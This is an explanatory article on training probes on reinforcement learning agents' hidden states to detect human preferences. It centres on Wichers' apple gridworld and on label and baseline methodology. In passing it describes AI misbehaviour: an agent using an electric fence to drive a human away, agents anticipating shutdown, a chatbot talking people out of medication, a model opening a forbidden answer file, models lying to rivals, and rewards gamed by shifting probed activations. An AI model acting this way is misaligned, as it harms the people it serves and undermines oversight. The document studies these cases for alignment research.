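# When probe accuracy shows that an agent represents human preferences

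## What a probe on an agent's hidden state can and cannot show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether those activations carry information about some property. The network stays fixed while the probe learns. Researchers first used probes on language and image models and later on reinforcement learning agents, which learn to act by trial and error. If the property is whether a person in the agent's environment has what they want, a high probe score may be evidence that the agent has learned about human preferences, but it may also mean that the answer was plainly visible in the agent's inputs and remained in its activations.

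### Agents and hidden states

A reinforcement learning agent and its environment take turns. In the scheme of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent holds an internal state and feeds it to a policy, which is the rule that picks an action. The environment responds with a new observation, for instance an image of a grid. The agent then updates its internal state and the cycle repeats:

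next state = update(previous state, action, new observation)

The environment also returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. When the agent is a neural network, its layers compute numbers called activations on the way from observation to action. The agent's hidden state consists of these activations and any memory it carries from one step to the next.

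Some agents have no memory and compute their hidden state from the current frame alone, while recurrent agents also carry activations forward from earlier steps. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines an agent's state as a function of its whole history of observations, actions and rewards, and a recurrent agent's hidden state fits that definition.

### Training and scoring a probe

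*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the term "probe" and compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. To build a probe for preferences, a researcher runs the trained agent, records its hidden state at many steps, and labels each record 1 if the person is satisfied at that step and 0 if not. The researcher then fits the probe to some of the records and scores it on the rest. Each episode (a complete run from start to finish) should stay on one side of the split, because neighbouring steps of a run are very similar. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) splits the data this way for a set of recurrent agents.

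The simplest score is accuracy, the share of labels the probe gets right, but it misleads when one label is common. If the person is satisfied in 90% of states, a probe that always answers "satisfied" is 90% accurate without using the hidden state. Allchin corrects for this by measuring how far a probe closes the gap between the majority share (the share of the most common label) and perfect accuracy. The score is (accuracy − majority share) / (1 − majority share), so 95% accuracy in this example scores 0.5.

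The other common score is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The always-satisfied probe gets 0.5 however common satisfaction is. But when positive cases are rare, most of a probe's flags can be wrong even if its AUC is high. Suppose a person is angry in 100 of 10,000 states, and a probe with an AUC of 0.9 flags 90 of those and a tenth of the calm ones. Then 990 of its 1,080 flags are false alarms.

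What a probe's accuracy shows also depends on the type of probe. A linear probe makes its prediction from a weighted sum of the activations, while a multilayer probe is a small neural network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe the linear version as a test of whether a property is linearly accessible, while the multilayer version can find properties stored in more complex forms. But a multilayer probe's score is harder to interpret. A big enough probe on raw pixels is an image classifier, and *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out that a large probe may learn the task by itself, in which case its score describes the probe more than the network.

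Pimentel and colleagues argue against small probes on the grounds that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation holds (reviewed in Belinkov 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). That seems right for that purpose, but for agents the more interesting question is usually how easily the information can be extracted.

A low score doesn't show that the property is absent, because the probe may be too simple to find it. Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from low accuracy among the improper uses of probes.

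### Why look for preferences there

It is hard to express what people want as a reward function. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent's behaviour. The researchers trained a second network to predict people's choices and used its predictions as the agent's reward. This took between thirty minutes and five hours of human time per task. People had to keep comparing clips while the agent trained, because otherwise it could exploit mistakes in the learned reward.

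*RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020) proposes using a probe to read out what an agent has already learned about human preferences. An agent that works among people will probably have to learn what they want in order to do its own task, and it passes through far more states than anyone could label. The probe might therefore need only a few labels, and its output could serve as a reward for further training. A developer could also use the probe to check whether the agent registers that somebody is unhappy.

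Researchers have already used read-outs as rewards, although the working cases come from language models and concern narrower properties than human preferences. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model according to probes that predict whether it has properly withdrawn or corrected a false statement. The full system, including the probes, made 58% fewer false statements than the original model, though only 10 of those 58 points came from the model itself making fewer. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a language model solved number puzzles with an answer file nearby that it had been instructed not to open. Penalising a direction in the model's activations reduced the rate at which it opened the file to 0.4% or less, whereas discarding the runs in which it did so had not reliably worked.

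The premise that the agent will have to learn the preference deserves more doubt than it usually gets. Allchin tested a similar premise with hidden automata, small machines that move between a few states as symbols arrive. The agent sees every symbol, chooses some of them, and earns a reward only if the machine ends in an accepting state. To play well, it generally needs to track the machine's state, which it never sees. On 106 of 153 randomly generated automata, the trained agents failed to do this. A probe for the true state closed less than half the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy, even though the same kind of network could represent the state when trained on the right answers directly. So an incentive to learn something does not guarantee that an agent learns it. But agents that failed to track the state rarely did well, reaching 85% of the best achievable success rate in only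 2 of the 106 cases. These proportions depend on the mix of automata Allchin chose, but they support a weaker premise, that if an agent succeeds at a task that depends on someone's preferences, it has probably learned to track them.

### Representing a preference and sharing it

An agent can track what somebody wants without wanting it too. In the gridworld that Wichers used, a simulated human gets angry and starts taking apples back if the agent takes too many. The agent can scare the human off with an electric fence, which reduces the agent's reward while it is on. The best strategy is to switch on the fence just before the human gets angry, so an agent that represents this anger very accurately will be very good at keeping the human away.

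Wichers argues more generally that even an agent whose goals conflict with ours would need to understand human values to predict when people will shut it down. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that language models must acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, but adds that a system can know what these mean without being motivated by them. *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of ChatGPT, which seems to understand that psychotic people should take their medication but has talked some of them out of taking it.

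If a probe correctly reads human anger from the fence-building agent's hidden state, a developer can use the probe to build a reward that trains another agent to avoid causing anger, without knowing what the first agent does with that information. But the developer would need to know this to trust the first agent, and even a perfect probe score doesn't show it.

### What the inputs already contained

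Probe results are hard to interpret mainly because an agent computes its hidden state from its inputs, so whatever a probe finds was already in those inputs in some form. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion. A printout of the image file in hexadecimal code contains at least as much information as the picture, but a person would need the picture to recognize the lion in time to escape. A network's layers can discard or rearrange information about the input but cannot add any, a theorem called the data processing inequality.

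However, rearranging information can make it much easier for a linear probe to read. When Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes to ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of images and the probe on the deepest block misclassified 31%. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a similar result for goals, using a model trained on recordings of purposeful behaviour in a gridworld. The subgoals were not labelled in the recordings, yet linear probes could predict them, with accuracy rising from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network.

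Information about human preferences is especially likely to be present in an agent's inputs. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) observes that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves, and shows that an algorithm can infer some of their preferences from the state of such an environment alone. A probe on an agent that sees a lived-in room may therefore succeed because the preferences can be inferred from the room itself.

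For a recurrent agent, "inputs" has to mean the entire history. In the simplest of Allchin's automata, the symbols are 0s and 1s, and the agent wins if the number of 1s is even at the end. The latest symbol gives almost no information about whether the count so far is even, while the full sequence determines it. If an agent keeps the count, a probe on its hidden state would easily beat a probe on the current symbol, and someone who compared only those two might conclude that the agent held information its inputs lacked. The agent has remembered and combined what it saw, which is a real achievement, but a comparison with a single symbol cannot distinguish this from a more interesting sort of knowledge.

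### Four claims

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether the number is high or low. The answer depends on the comparison, and the comparison depends on what the score is supposed to support. For preferences there are four candidates, each saying more about the agent than the one before:

1. The label is decodable from the hidden state. Test: the score on held-out episodes against guessing, with a check that the probe has not just memorised its examples.
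2. The agent has made the label easier to read than it was in the inputs. Test: a probe for the same label on the inputs, including a comparison of how much data and complexity each probe needs.
3. The agent did this because its task rewarded it. Test: the same probe on an agent trained in the same environment with a reward that ignores the human's preferences.
4. The agent's behaviour depends on it. Test: alter or erase the information in the hidden state while the agent runs, and see whether its actions change.

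The later claims in this list do not always imply the earlier ones. An agent could act on a preference that was already easy to read in its inputs, which would make the last claim true and the second false. But people tend to move from each claim to the next, and each step needs its own evidence.

A label can become easier for a probe to read without any reward. Alain and Bengio applied linear probes to an untrained digit-recognition network with random weights, and the error fell from 8% at the input to 2% at a deeper layer, because randomly mixing the pixels was enough to help the probe.

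High probe accuracy also doesn't show that the agent uses the information the probe recovers. In one of Allchin's tasks, where the agent wins if the sequence ends in 101, the probe recovered the automaton's state well. Allchin then edited the hidden state along the direction the probe had found and checked whether the agent's preferred action changed to match the new state. Across five training runs, it did so in between 4% and 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for edits of the same size in a random direction. In two of the five agents, the probe-based edits worked no better than the random ones. Those two agents may still have used the state, since they may have kept a second copy that the edit missed, but their probe scores didn't indicate that the edits would work less well on them.

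The evidence required depends on what the probe is used for. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) uses probes to predict when a language-model agent is about to need something from its memory. The paper compares the hidden states with the visible text and describes its claims as predictive rather than causal, which is enough for a controller that fetches the memory in time. A probe used as a reward must also do better than a model trained on the agent's inputs with the same number of labels, because otherwise a developer could skip the agent and train on the inputs directly. Using a probe to predict how an agent will treat an angry person requires showing that the agent's representation of the anger changes what the agent does.

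## The gridworld experiment that claimed an agent had learned human preferences

The idea of looking for human preferences in an agent's hidden state goes back to February 2020. Wichers, a researcher at Google, trained an agent to collect apples near a simulated human, then used a probe to predict from the agent's activations whether the human was content. The paper is short, with a single table of results. Wichers compared the agent's hidden state with its inputs and with the hidden state of an agent that had no reason to learn the preference, but didn't test whether the agent acts on the information the probe finds.

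Earlier work had used a similar probe to predict other agents' goals. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks, then used a linear probe on one agent's hidden state to predict where each of the others would end up. At first, one agent went to the same landmark in 99% of successful episodes, so a constant guess would have been almost perfect for that agent, and they had to shuffle the agents' order to get a meaningful test. After that, probes on the first hidden layer were right 50% to 70% of the time, against 33% for guessing, and did better than linear probes on the observations. The agents had no memory, so their hidden layers had only made information in the observations easier to read. Wichers probed for preferences instead of destinations and added the agent with no reason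 to learn them.

### The game

The top of the agent's screen shows the human and the apples collected so far, and the bottom shows the agent and its buttons. At each step the agent can move left, move right or press the button beneath it. One button collects apples, which earns reward, and another turns on the electric fence, which reduces reward at every step. If the angry human tries to take an apple while the fence is on, the fence scares the human away and then switches off.

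The agent has to predict the human's anger before it happens, because it wastes reward if it turns the fence on too early and loses apples, and therefore reward, if it waits too long. The collected apples shown on the screen are a good basis for this prediction, because the human's mood depends on how many apples the agent has taken.

Wichers drew the human as horizontal stripes and the apples as vertical stripes on a checkerboard, and randomised the colours and the positions of the buttons and apples. This made it hard for a probe to succeed by checking one pixel or one colour. Episodes lasted a random number of steps, and the screen showed the time remaining.

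### The probes and their scores

The agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs). *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) used this design to play video games from screen pixels. A DQN estimates the total future reward the agent can expect from taking each possible action now, with later rewards counting somewhat less. These estimates are called Q-values, and a trained agent normally picks the action with the highest one.

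Wichers recorded activations from the last hidden layer, just before the Q-values. The preference label was 0 if the human was angry or the fence had scared the human away, and 1 otherwise. The main probe was a neural network trained on 50 labelled examples and scored by AUC on another 500. Wichers averaged 10 such runs and, for the probes on activations, repeated the process on the four agents that earned the most reward. Wichers also used another 100 labelled examples at a time to choose each probe's settings, so the full procedure used more than 50 labels, as it did for the baselines.

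A simpler method used the single activation with the highest AUC on the labelled examples as the predictor. Wichers also tried compressing the activations first, using standard techniques fitted to about 20,000 unlabelled examples. Wichers tried clustering them too, but dropped this after poor early results.

Wichers then applied these methods to other inputs where they made sense. The probe for images was a convolutional network, a neural network designed for pictures. The no-incentive agent in the table played the same game but lost no reward when the human took apples.

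| What the probe reads | Neural network | Best single value | Compressed, then neural network | Compressed, then best single value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Image | 0.80 | – | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Agent's Q-values | 0.79 | 0.63 | – | – |
| No-incentive agent's hidden state | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Image, no-incentive version | 0.78 | – | 0.56 | 0.50 |
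| Autoencoder | 0.60 | – | – | – |

The paper gives no error bars. It also doesn't report how often the human was angry, which affects how well a probe can learn. If the human was angry or scared away in a tenth of the states, a probe's 50 labels would include only about five examples of those states.

### Better than the image, with 50 labels

The probe on the hidden state scored 0.13 higher than the probe on the image. The agent computed its hidden state from the image, so this only means that a convolutional network couldn't extract the answer as well from 50 labelled pictures.

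That's not very surprising. The convolutional network had to learn from 50 examples what the human and the apples look like in all their colours and positions, as well as how they relate to the label. The agent's network had already learned to interpret the screen during its training, which can be very long for a DQN. Mnih and colleagues trained theirs for ten million frames. The image probe had too little data, and with a few thousand labels it might well have caught up. Training both probes on increasing numbers of labels would have shown whether it did.

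Wichers concludes that extracting preferences from agents can make predictors more data efficient. That is a fair description of the 0.13, and it is useful if labels are expensive. But an agent's network could reduce the number of labels needed simply because it has learned to process visual input, without having learned anything about the human in particular.

An autoencoder compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. If any compact summary of the screen made the label easy to read, a probe on those numbers should have done well too. Wichers tuned the autoencoder until a person could count the apples in the rebuilt images, but a probe on the best of four versions reached an AUC of only 0.60. So compression alone doesn't explain the agent's score.

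The autoencoder is a weak baseline, however. Its training favours whatever affects the pixels, including the random colours, and doesn't reward storing the number of apples in a form that a probe could pick up from 50 examples. The no-incentive agent is a fairer comparison because it was trained to play the game.

### The agent with nothing to lose

A probe on the no-incentive agent's hidden state had an AUC of 0.79, barely above the 0.78 from the images in the same version of the game. The original agent's hidden state improved on the images by 0.13. If general visual skill explained that improvement, probes on the two agents should have worked about equally well. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper, and it suggests that the penalty caused the agent to learn something that made the human's state easier to read.

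The two agents behave differently, so they end up in different states, and one set of states might be harder to classify than the other. Wichers answers this by pointing to the image scores, which were almost the same in both versions. That helps, but it doesn't fully rule out the problem. An agent that loses nothing when the human takes apples has no reason to give up reward for a fence, so it would rarely scare the human away. Its negative examples would then nearly all be angry humans, while the original agent's would be a mixture of angry and frightened ones. A convolutional network could classify both sets equally well even if a probe on the hidden state couldn't, for instance because the original agent keeps track of whether its fence has just gone off.

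More importantly, without the penalty, an agent has no reason to learn about anything connected with it. The original agent needs to know roughly how many apples it has taken, whether the fence is on and whether it's time to go to the fence button, while the no-incentive agent can ignore all of this. The comparison therefore shows that the reward mattered, but not which of these things the agent learned because of it.

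### Value, apples or anger

An angry human is bad news for the agent, so a probe might predict anger just by reading how much reward the agent expects. The Q-values test this possibility. In the design used by Mnih and colleagues, the output layer computes each Q-value as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations:

Q(action) = weights for that action · hidden state + constant

Wichers doesn't describe the apple agents' architecture, but the standard one computes Q-values from the hidden state. If the agents used it, the hidden state contains all the information in the Q-values, and a flexible enough probe with plenty of data could never do worse on the hidden state, so only the size of the gap is informative. The agent has three Q-values, one for each action. If the probe had only been reading expected reward, these should have worked about as well as the whole layer. With 50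 labels they might even have worked better, because a probe with fewer inputs has less room to overfit. The three Q-values together scored 0.79, compared with 0.93 for the whole layer, and the best single Q-value scored only 0.63.

The low scores count against the idea that the probe reads only value. They are probably low because expected reward also depends on other things, such as the time left and the agent's distance from a button, so the same Q-value can occur with a calm human or an angry one. But the hidden state must also contain the information used to compute the Q-values, and some of that information is closely related to anger but distinct from it.

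One activation gave an AUC of 0.88, higher than the neural network probes got from any of the baselines, and Wichers concludes that the agent represents most of the information about human preferences in a single neuron. However, AUC only measures how well the activation ranks angry states above calm ones. A neuron whose activation rises with the number of apples the agent has collected would get a high AUC without representing anything about the human, because the human gets angry when that number is too high. A neuron that tracks when to press the fence button could also do well.

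Using the apple-counting neuron as a reward would train the next agent to take fewer apples. This would keep the human happy in the gridworld, but it would be useless with a human who gets angry about something else.

### Using the classifier as a reward

Wichers says in the abstract that the classifier can serve as an agent's reward function, but didn't try this and lists it as future work. The proposal is to train an agent on an imperfect reward, extract what it has learned about preferences, use that as the new reward, train further and repeat.

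An AUC of 0.93 doesn't give much assurance that the rounds would work. Wichers measured it on states that the apple agents visited, and an agent trained on the new reward would visit different ones. Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem in tests where the comparisons came from the task's true reward instead of from people. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the true one. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

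Another problem arises if the probe reads the same network that is being trained, because training changes the activations it reads. Later work has often used a frozen copy of the network for this reason. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains a model to generate tasks and rewards it using a probe on a frozen copy, so the model can't raise its reward by shifting the activations the probe reads. Even then, a probe that classifies held-out examples well can be useless as a reward if it gives nearly the same score to everything the model currently produces. In the number-puzzle experiments of *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, models rewarded through a frozen copy solved 71% of the puzzles honestly, compared with 48% to 60% for models rewarded through their own changing activations. So using a probe as a reward seems workable, but the gridworld paper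 doesn't provide the evidence for it.

### The follow-up at AI Safety Camp

Wichers and three others took the idea further at the 2020 AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out research projects. They published their results the following August. Wichers, Volpato and colleagues (2021), in *Extraction of human preferences*, tested three ways of getting the preference out of the agent:

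- Fine-tuning: take part of the agent's network, add new layers on top and train the result to predict the label.
- Reduced activations: compress the hidden state and train a predictor on the compressed version.
- Subnetworks: search for a subset of the agent's existing weights that predicts the label, by learning a score for each weight.

As before, the baseline was a convolutional network on the observations, and the team used 50 training and 500 validation examples and averaged the results over 10 runs.

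They returned to the gridworld and added an environment in VizDoom, a research platform built on the shooting game Doom. The agent could move left or right and fire. The simulated human appeared as a monster and attacked either the agent or an infected marine. The label was the target of the attack.

| Method | AUC, gridworld | AUC, VizDoom |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Convolutional network on observations | 0.89 | 0.82 |
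| Reduced activations | 0.82 | – |
| Subnetwork | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Fine-tuning beat the baseline by 0.02 in the gridworld but did not beat it in VizDoom, and the other methods did worse than the baseline. The team stopped after the VizDoom result. By then they had also started on an environment based on StarCraft II, but training an agent there was unstable and took a lot of compute.

The change in the gridworld baseline is probably the most striking result. With the same number of training labels, the image probe scored 0.80 in the original paper and 0.89 in the follow-up post, which removed most of the hidden state's advantage. Better tuning of the convolutional network could explain this. The game may also have changed, since the human operates the fence in the post and the agent operates it in the paper. Compressed activations scored almost as well as full ones in the paper (0.92 against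 0.93), but only 0.82 in the post. Results that vary this much between two implementations by overlapping teams aren't a solid basis for a claim about agents in general, and without error bars it's unclear whether the hidden state's remaining 0.02 advantage is more than noise.

The follow-up is more informative about the method than about the agents. The post doesn't report a no-incentive agent, so it can't replicate the strongest comparison in the paper. It also doesn't report how well the VizDoom agent played. If the agent played badly, it may never have learned whom the human was attacking, and then the team would have had nothing to extract.

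A commenter on the post suggested, in response to the null result, that the method can only show something if the preference is neither too easy nor too hard to read from the environment. "Too many apples" may be too easy, because a predictor trained on the observations can learn it directly. Judging how sublime a haiku is would be too hard, because the agent would probably do no better than the predictor. There should be preferences in between that the agent has learned but that a predictor trained on the observations learns poorly. A team member agreed and said the team had chosen its environments and preferences mostly by intuition.

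This fits the gridworld, where a baseline of 0.89 left little room for improvement. It fits VizDoom less well, because the baseline's AUC there was only 0.82 and using the agent's network didn't raise it. Either the agent hadn't learned who was under attack, or fine-tuning failed to extract it, or the observations didn't contain enough information to do better. Training the baseline on far more labels would help distinguish these explanations. If its AUC rose well above 0.82, the observations did contain enough information for the agent to do better.

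## Choosing labels that separate a preference from what goes with it

More labelled examples only help if the labels mark the right thing. Before training a probe, a researcher has to decide what a 1 and a 0 stand for, and a "human preference" label could mark at least four things:

| The label marks | In the gridworld | What would separate it from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the person is satisfied now | The human is calm | A human who gets angry but leaves the apples alone |
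| What the person prefers across states | How many apples the human will let the agent take | Humans with different limits |
| What the person will do next | The human is about to take an apple | A human who sometimes takes apples while calm |
| How much reward the agent is about to lose | The value of the apples the human is about to take | Apples that cost the agent nothing when it loses them |

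In the gridworld these nearly always go together, because taking too many apples angers the human, who then takes some back at the agent's expense. A probe that predicted any one of these would also predict the others well. Wichers used a label close to the first row. The second row can't be tested in this gridworld because the paper describes only one kind of human, so a probe has no difference in preferences to predict.

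A human whom the fence has scared away still counts as unsatisfied but presumably isn't about to take any apples, so in those states an unsatisfied human is not a danger to the agent. Scoring the probe separately on them would have been an easy way to check whether it tracked the human's satisfaction or the danger to the agent, but the paper reports only one overall AUC for each probe.

Another gridworld has the same problem. Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapted an experiment in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competes with a dominant one for food. Their agent gains 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant animal can't see and loses 1,000 for eating food that it can. In three of the four types of agent they trained, a linear probe could reliably predict whether the dominant animal saw the food. But this label also determines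 whether eating the food gains or loses points, so a probe that only distinguished good food from bad would have scored just as well. Adding a dominant animal that doesn't mind sharing would separate whether the food is seen from whether it is good to eat.

### Two humans with different limits

In a hypothetical version of the apple game, one kind of human gets angry if the agent has more than 3 apples, and another kind gets angry if it has more than 6. The first kind appears in 90% of episodes. With either kind, the agent has 4 to 6 apples in 30% of states.

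Now take a probe that reads only the apple count. With 3 apples or fewer both humans are calm, and with 7 or more both are angry, so the probe gets all of these states right. With 4 to 6 apples its best guess is "angry", because the first human is nine times as common. This is wrong only when the second human is there:

error rate = 10% × 30% = 3%

The probe is right 97% of the time without using any information about who the human is, but it is wrong about the second human in every state with 4 to 6 apples. On a test set of only those states, half from each human, its accuracy is 50%, which is chance.

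Switching to AUC doesn't expose the problem. If 40% of states have 3 apples or fewer and 30% have 7 or more, the apple count alone has an AUC of about 0.98 on the full data. The probe also can't easily learn the difference from a small random sample, because only one or two of 50 labelled states would show the second human with 4 to 6 apples.

The probe therefore has to be tested on the states where the two accounts disagree, but that test isn't enough by itself. With 4 to 6 apples, the first human is always angry and the second always calm, so a probe that only recognised which human was present would score 100%. That probe would fail when the agent has 2 apples and both humans are calm. To support the claim that the hidden state combines the human's limit with the apple count, a probe has to do well on both sets of states.

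The agent also needs some way to tell the humans apart, such as their colour or how they reacted earlier in the episode. Otherwise even an ideal agent would score 50% on the balanced test.

### Probes that learned something else

In the apple example, the two accounts disagree in 3% of states. If they never disagree in the training data, more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls this "perfect aliasing" and demonstrates it with a language model trained on a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a linear probe to predict the true bit using only conversations with allies, where the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same.

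This probe had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The activations did still contain the information, although the model may only have kept a copy of the bit from its prompt.

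Ordinary held-out data doesn't reveal this. In another of Jayabahu's tests, two probes had perfect accuracy on held-out conversations with allies, but AUCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

Labels that only partly overlap with another feature cause trouble too. Researchers have used probes to look for "evaluation awareness", a language model's representation of whether it is being tested. They usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which also differ in layout. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) had ordinary requests rewritten in the style of benchmark questions, and a standard probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. When Devbunova trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and layout, the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. That figure may overstate the improvement, because the conversational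 "tests" all came from one dialogue dataset, which the new probe may have partly learned to recognise.

A probe can detect something fairly well without being trained on any examples of it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe on an image network to detect horses, for example, and collected pictures without horses that it misclassified as horses. They then trained a second probe to distinguish those pictures from other pictures without horses. Across 148 concepts, these second probes detected the real thing with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Some information about horses reached the second probe indirectly, because the first probe was trained on horses and its errors determined the second probe's training pictures. Still, most of the accuracy above guessing was available from things that merely resemble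 the concept or appear near it.

The same problem affects probes meant to detect deception. *Position* (2026), a paper on the standard of evidence in misalignment research, tested existing probes on harmless falsehoods, such as sarcasm, playing a medieval peasant or translating a deceptive line. The probes often flagged these as deception.

### Collecting and splitting the data

The first rule is to vary the preference independently of the scene and the reward. In the apple game, this means drawing the human's limit at random in each episode, regardless of the layout and colours. The agent should sometimes lose no reward when the human is angry and lose some when the human is calm. Reversing a preference is a stronger version of this. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) includes an evil persona whose preferences tend to oppose those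 of the model's usual persona.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, did something similar with abilities. Their agents played the cooking game Overcooked with partners whose speeds at two tasks varied independently from episode to episode. At the first step, before an agent had seen its partner work, linear probes for the partner's speed did no better than a baseline trained on random data, but they improved as the episode went on. The same check is useful for preferences. If a probe can predict a hidden preference before the person has done anything to reveal it, something else in the scene probably indicates it.

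Researchers should split the data by person as well as by episode. Suppose one person is satisfied in 90% of states and another in 10%, and the dataset has equally many states from each. The labels are balanced overall, but a probe that only identifies the person is right 90% of the time and has an AUC of 0.90. Putting all of a person's episodes in either the training set or the test set prevents the probe from using what it has memorised about that person.

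Examples that share a source belong on the same side of the train/test split. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) probed a language model for which of two replies a person had preferred. The first version of the paper turned each pair of replies into two examples, one the exact negative of the other, and split the examples at random, so the test set contained negatives of training examples. A linear probe scored 84.5% on that split and 61.5% in the corrected version. Leaks can also lower scores. Another of Kirin's probes, which judged replies one at a time, scored only 21.75% because it tended to give a test reply the label of its partner in the training set, and partners always had opposite labels. After the correction it scored 54.9%.

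It also helps to test the probe on whole kinds of preference that were left out of its training data. A researcher could train it on humans with limits of 3 and 6, then test it on humans with a limit of 5, or on humans who care about which apples the agent takes instead of how many. Mon-Williams and colleagues tested their agents with partners whose speeds came from a different set than in training, although two speeds appeared in both sets. This shows whether the agent can cope with new partners, but to support a claim about the probe, a researcher would also have to leave partners out of the probe's training data. When there are only a few people or kinds of preference, the result may depend heavily on which ones the researcher holds out. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting how stable a probe's results are across data splits and random seeds.

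Paired states make the comparison sharper. In Jayabahu's game, the two prompts in a pair are identical except for the word "ally" or "rival". In the apple game, a pair could show the same screen with 5 apples after two different histories, one with each human. However, the agent must be able to detect the difference. An agent with no memory will have identical hidden states if the two screens are identical. Kirin had a similar problem when the software cut off the ends of long conversations, where the two replies differed. That left 8.1% of the held-out pairs identical, and the scoring rule counted all of them as errors.

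Finally, a probe shouldn't be able to get the top score by always giving the same answer, as it nearly could in the game with three landmarks. AUC prevents this, and so does balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on satisfied and unsatisfied cases. But some biases are less obvious than always answering "satisfied". Kirin had also trained a larger network to compare the replies, and in the first version of the paper, the preferred reply always came first when the network was tested. The network had learned to favour whichever reply came first, so it scored 94.9% in that order and 19.2% with the replies swapped. It scored 64.7% when a pair counted as correct only if the preferred reply won on average over both orders.

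### When the labels come from real people

A simulated human's anger is a variable in a program, so its label is exact. Real people's preferences have to be inferred from their ratings and choices, which can be wrong in two ways.

Random labeling mistakes mostly limit the probe's score. If raters give the wrong label 20% of the time at random, even a probe that perfectly predicts the preference will agree with only about 80% of the labels. Kirin used replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between chatbot replies, and notes that its labels are noisy. So the low corrected scores may partly reflect the labels rather than the hidden states. The linear probe at least detected more than a preference for long replies, since always choosing the longer reply matched the labels only 51.8% of the time.

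Systematic labeling mistakes are worse than random ones, because more labels only teach the probe to reproduce them. If raters watch videos and mark people as satisfied when they smile, a probe that only detects smiles could get a perfect score and still be wrong about anyone who smiles just to be polite.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) shows that a probe meant to detect whether a language model's answer is correct can instead follow whether the model, asked afterwards, says it is correct. The two usually agree, so Lu compared correct answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed. The probe was a direction in the model's activations, computed from correct and incorrect answers alone, using either maths questions or film trivia, and tested on the other subject. In all eight tests, covering four models and both subjects, it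 tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones, with AUCs between 0.567 and 0.874.

Lu kept only answers that the model judged confidently, so the experiment doesn't show how common such conflicts are. But the directions followed the model's judgement even though the labels recorded correctness. The risk is probably greater with human preferences, because the label is often the rater's judgement itself.

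Applying Lu's design to people would require a second measure of what they want. Researchers could ask the person in the video as well as the observer, or ask people again after they have lived with what they chose. The cases where the two measures disagree would form the test set. Holding out some raters is easier, but it only catches a probe that has learned one rater's habits, not one that has learned a bias all the raters share.

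## Measuring what the hidden state adds to the agent's inputs

Once the labels separate the preference from whatever correlates with it, the next step is to train a second probe, the input baseline, to predict the same label from the agent's inputs, and then compare the two probes' scores. Researchers disagreed in 2020 and 2021 about what this comparison can show, because the hidden state can't contain any information about the label that the inputs don't.

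### The hidden state has no extra information

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. It starts from the entropy of the label, H(label), which is the uncertainty about it in bits. If a person is satisfied half the time, the entropy is 1 bit. If they are satisfied 90% of the time, it is only 0.47 bits, because "satisfied" is already a good guess. Seeing the input reduces the uncertainty to H(label | input), and the mutual information is the difference:

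I(input; label) = H(label) − H(label | input)

The data processing inequality states that applying a function f to the input can't increase this:

I(f(input); label) ≤ I(input; label)

Once training is over, an agent's network is a fixed function of what the agent has received. Anyone who has the inputs can compute that function themselves, so the hidden state can't have more mutual information with the label than the inputs have. This assumes that "inputs" covers the whole history, including the agent's past actions if the network receives them.

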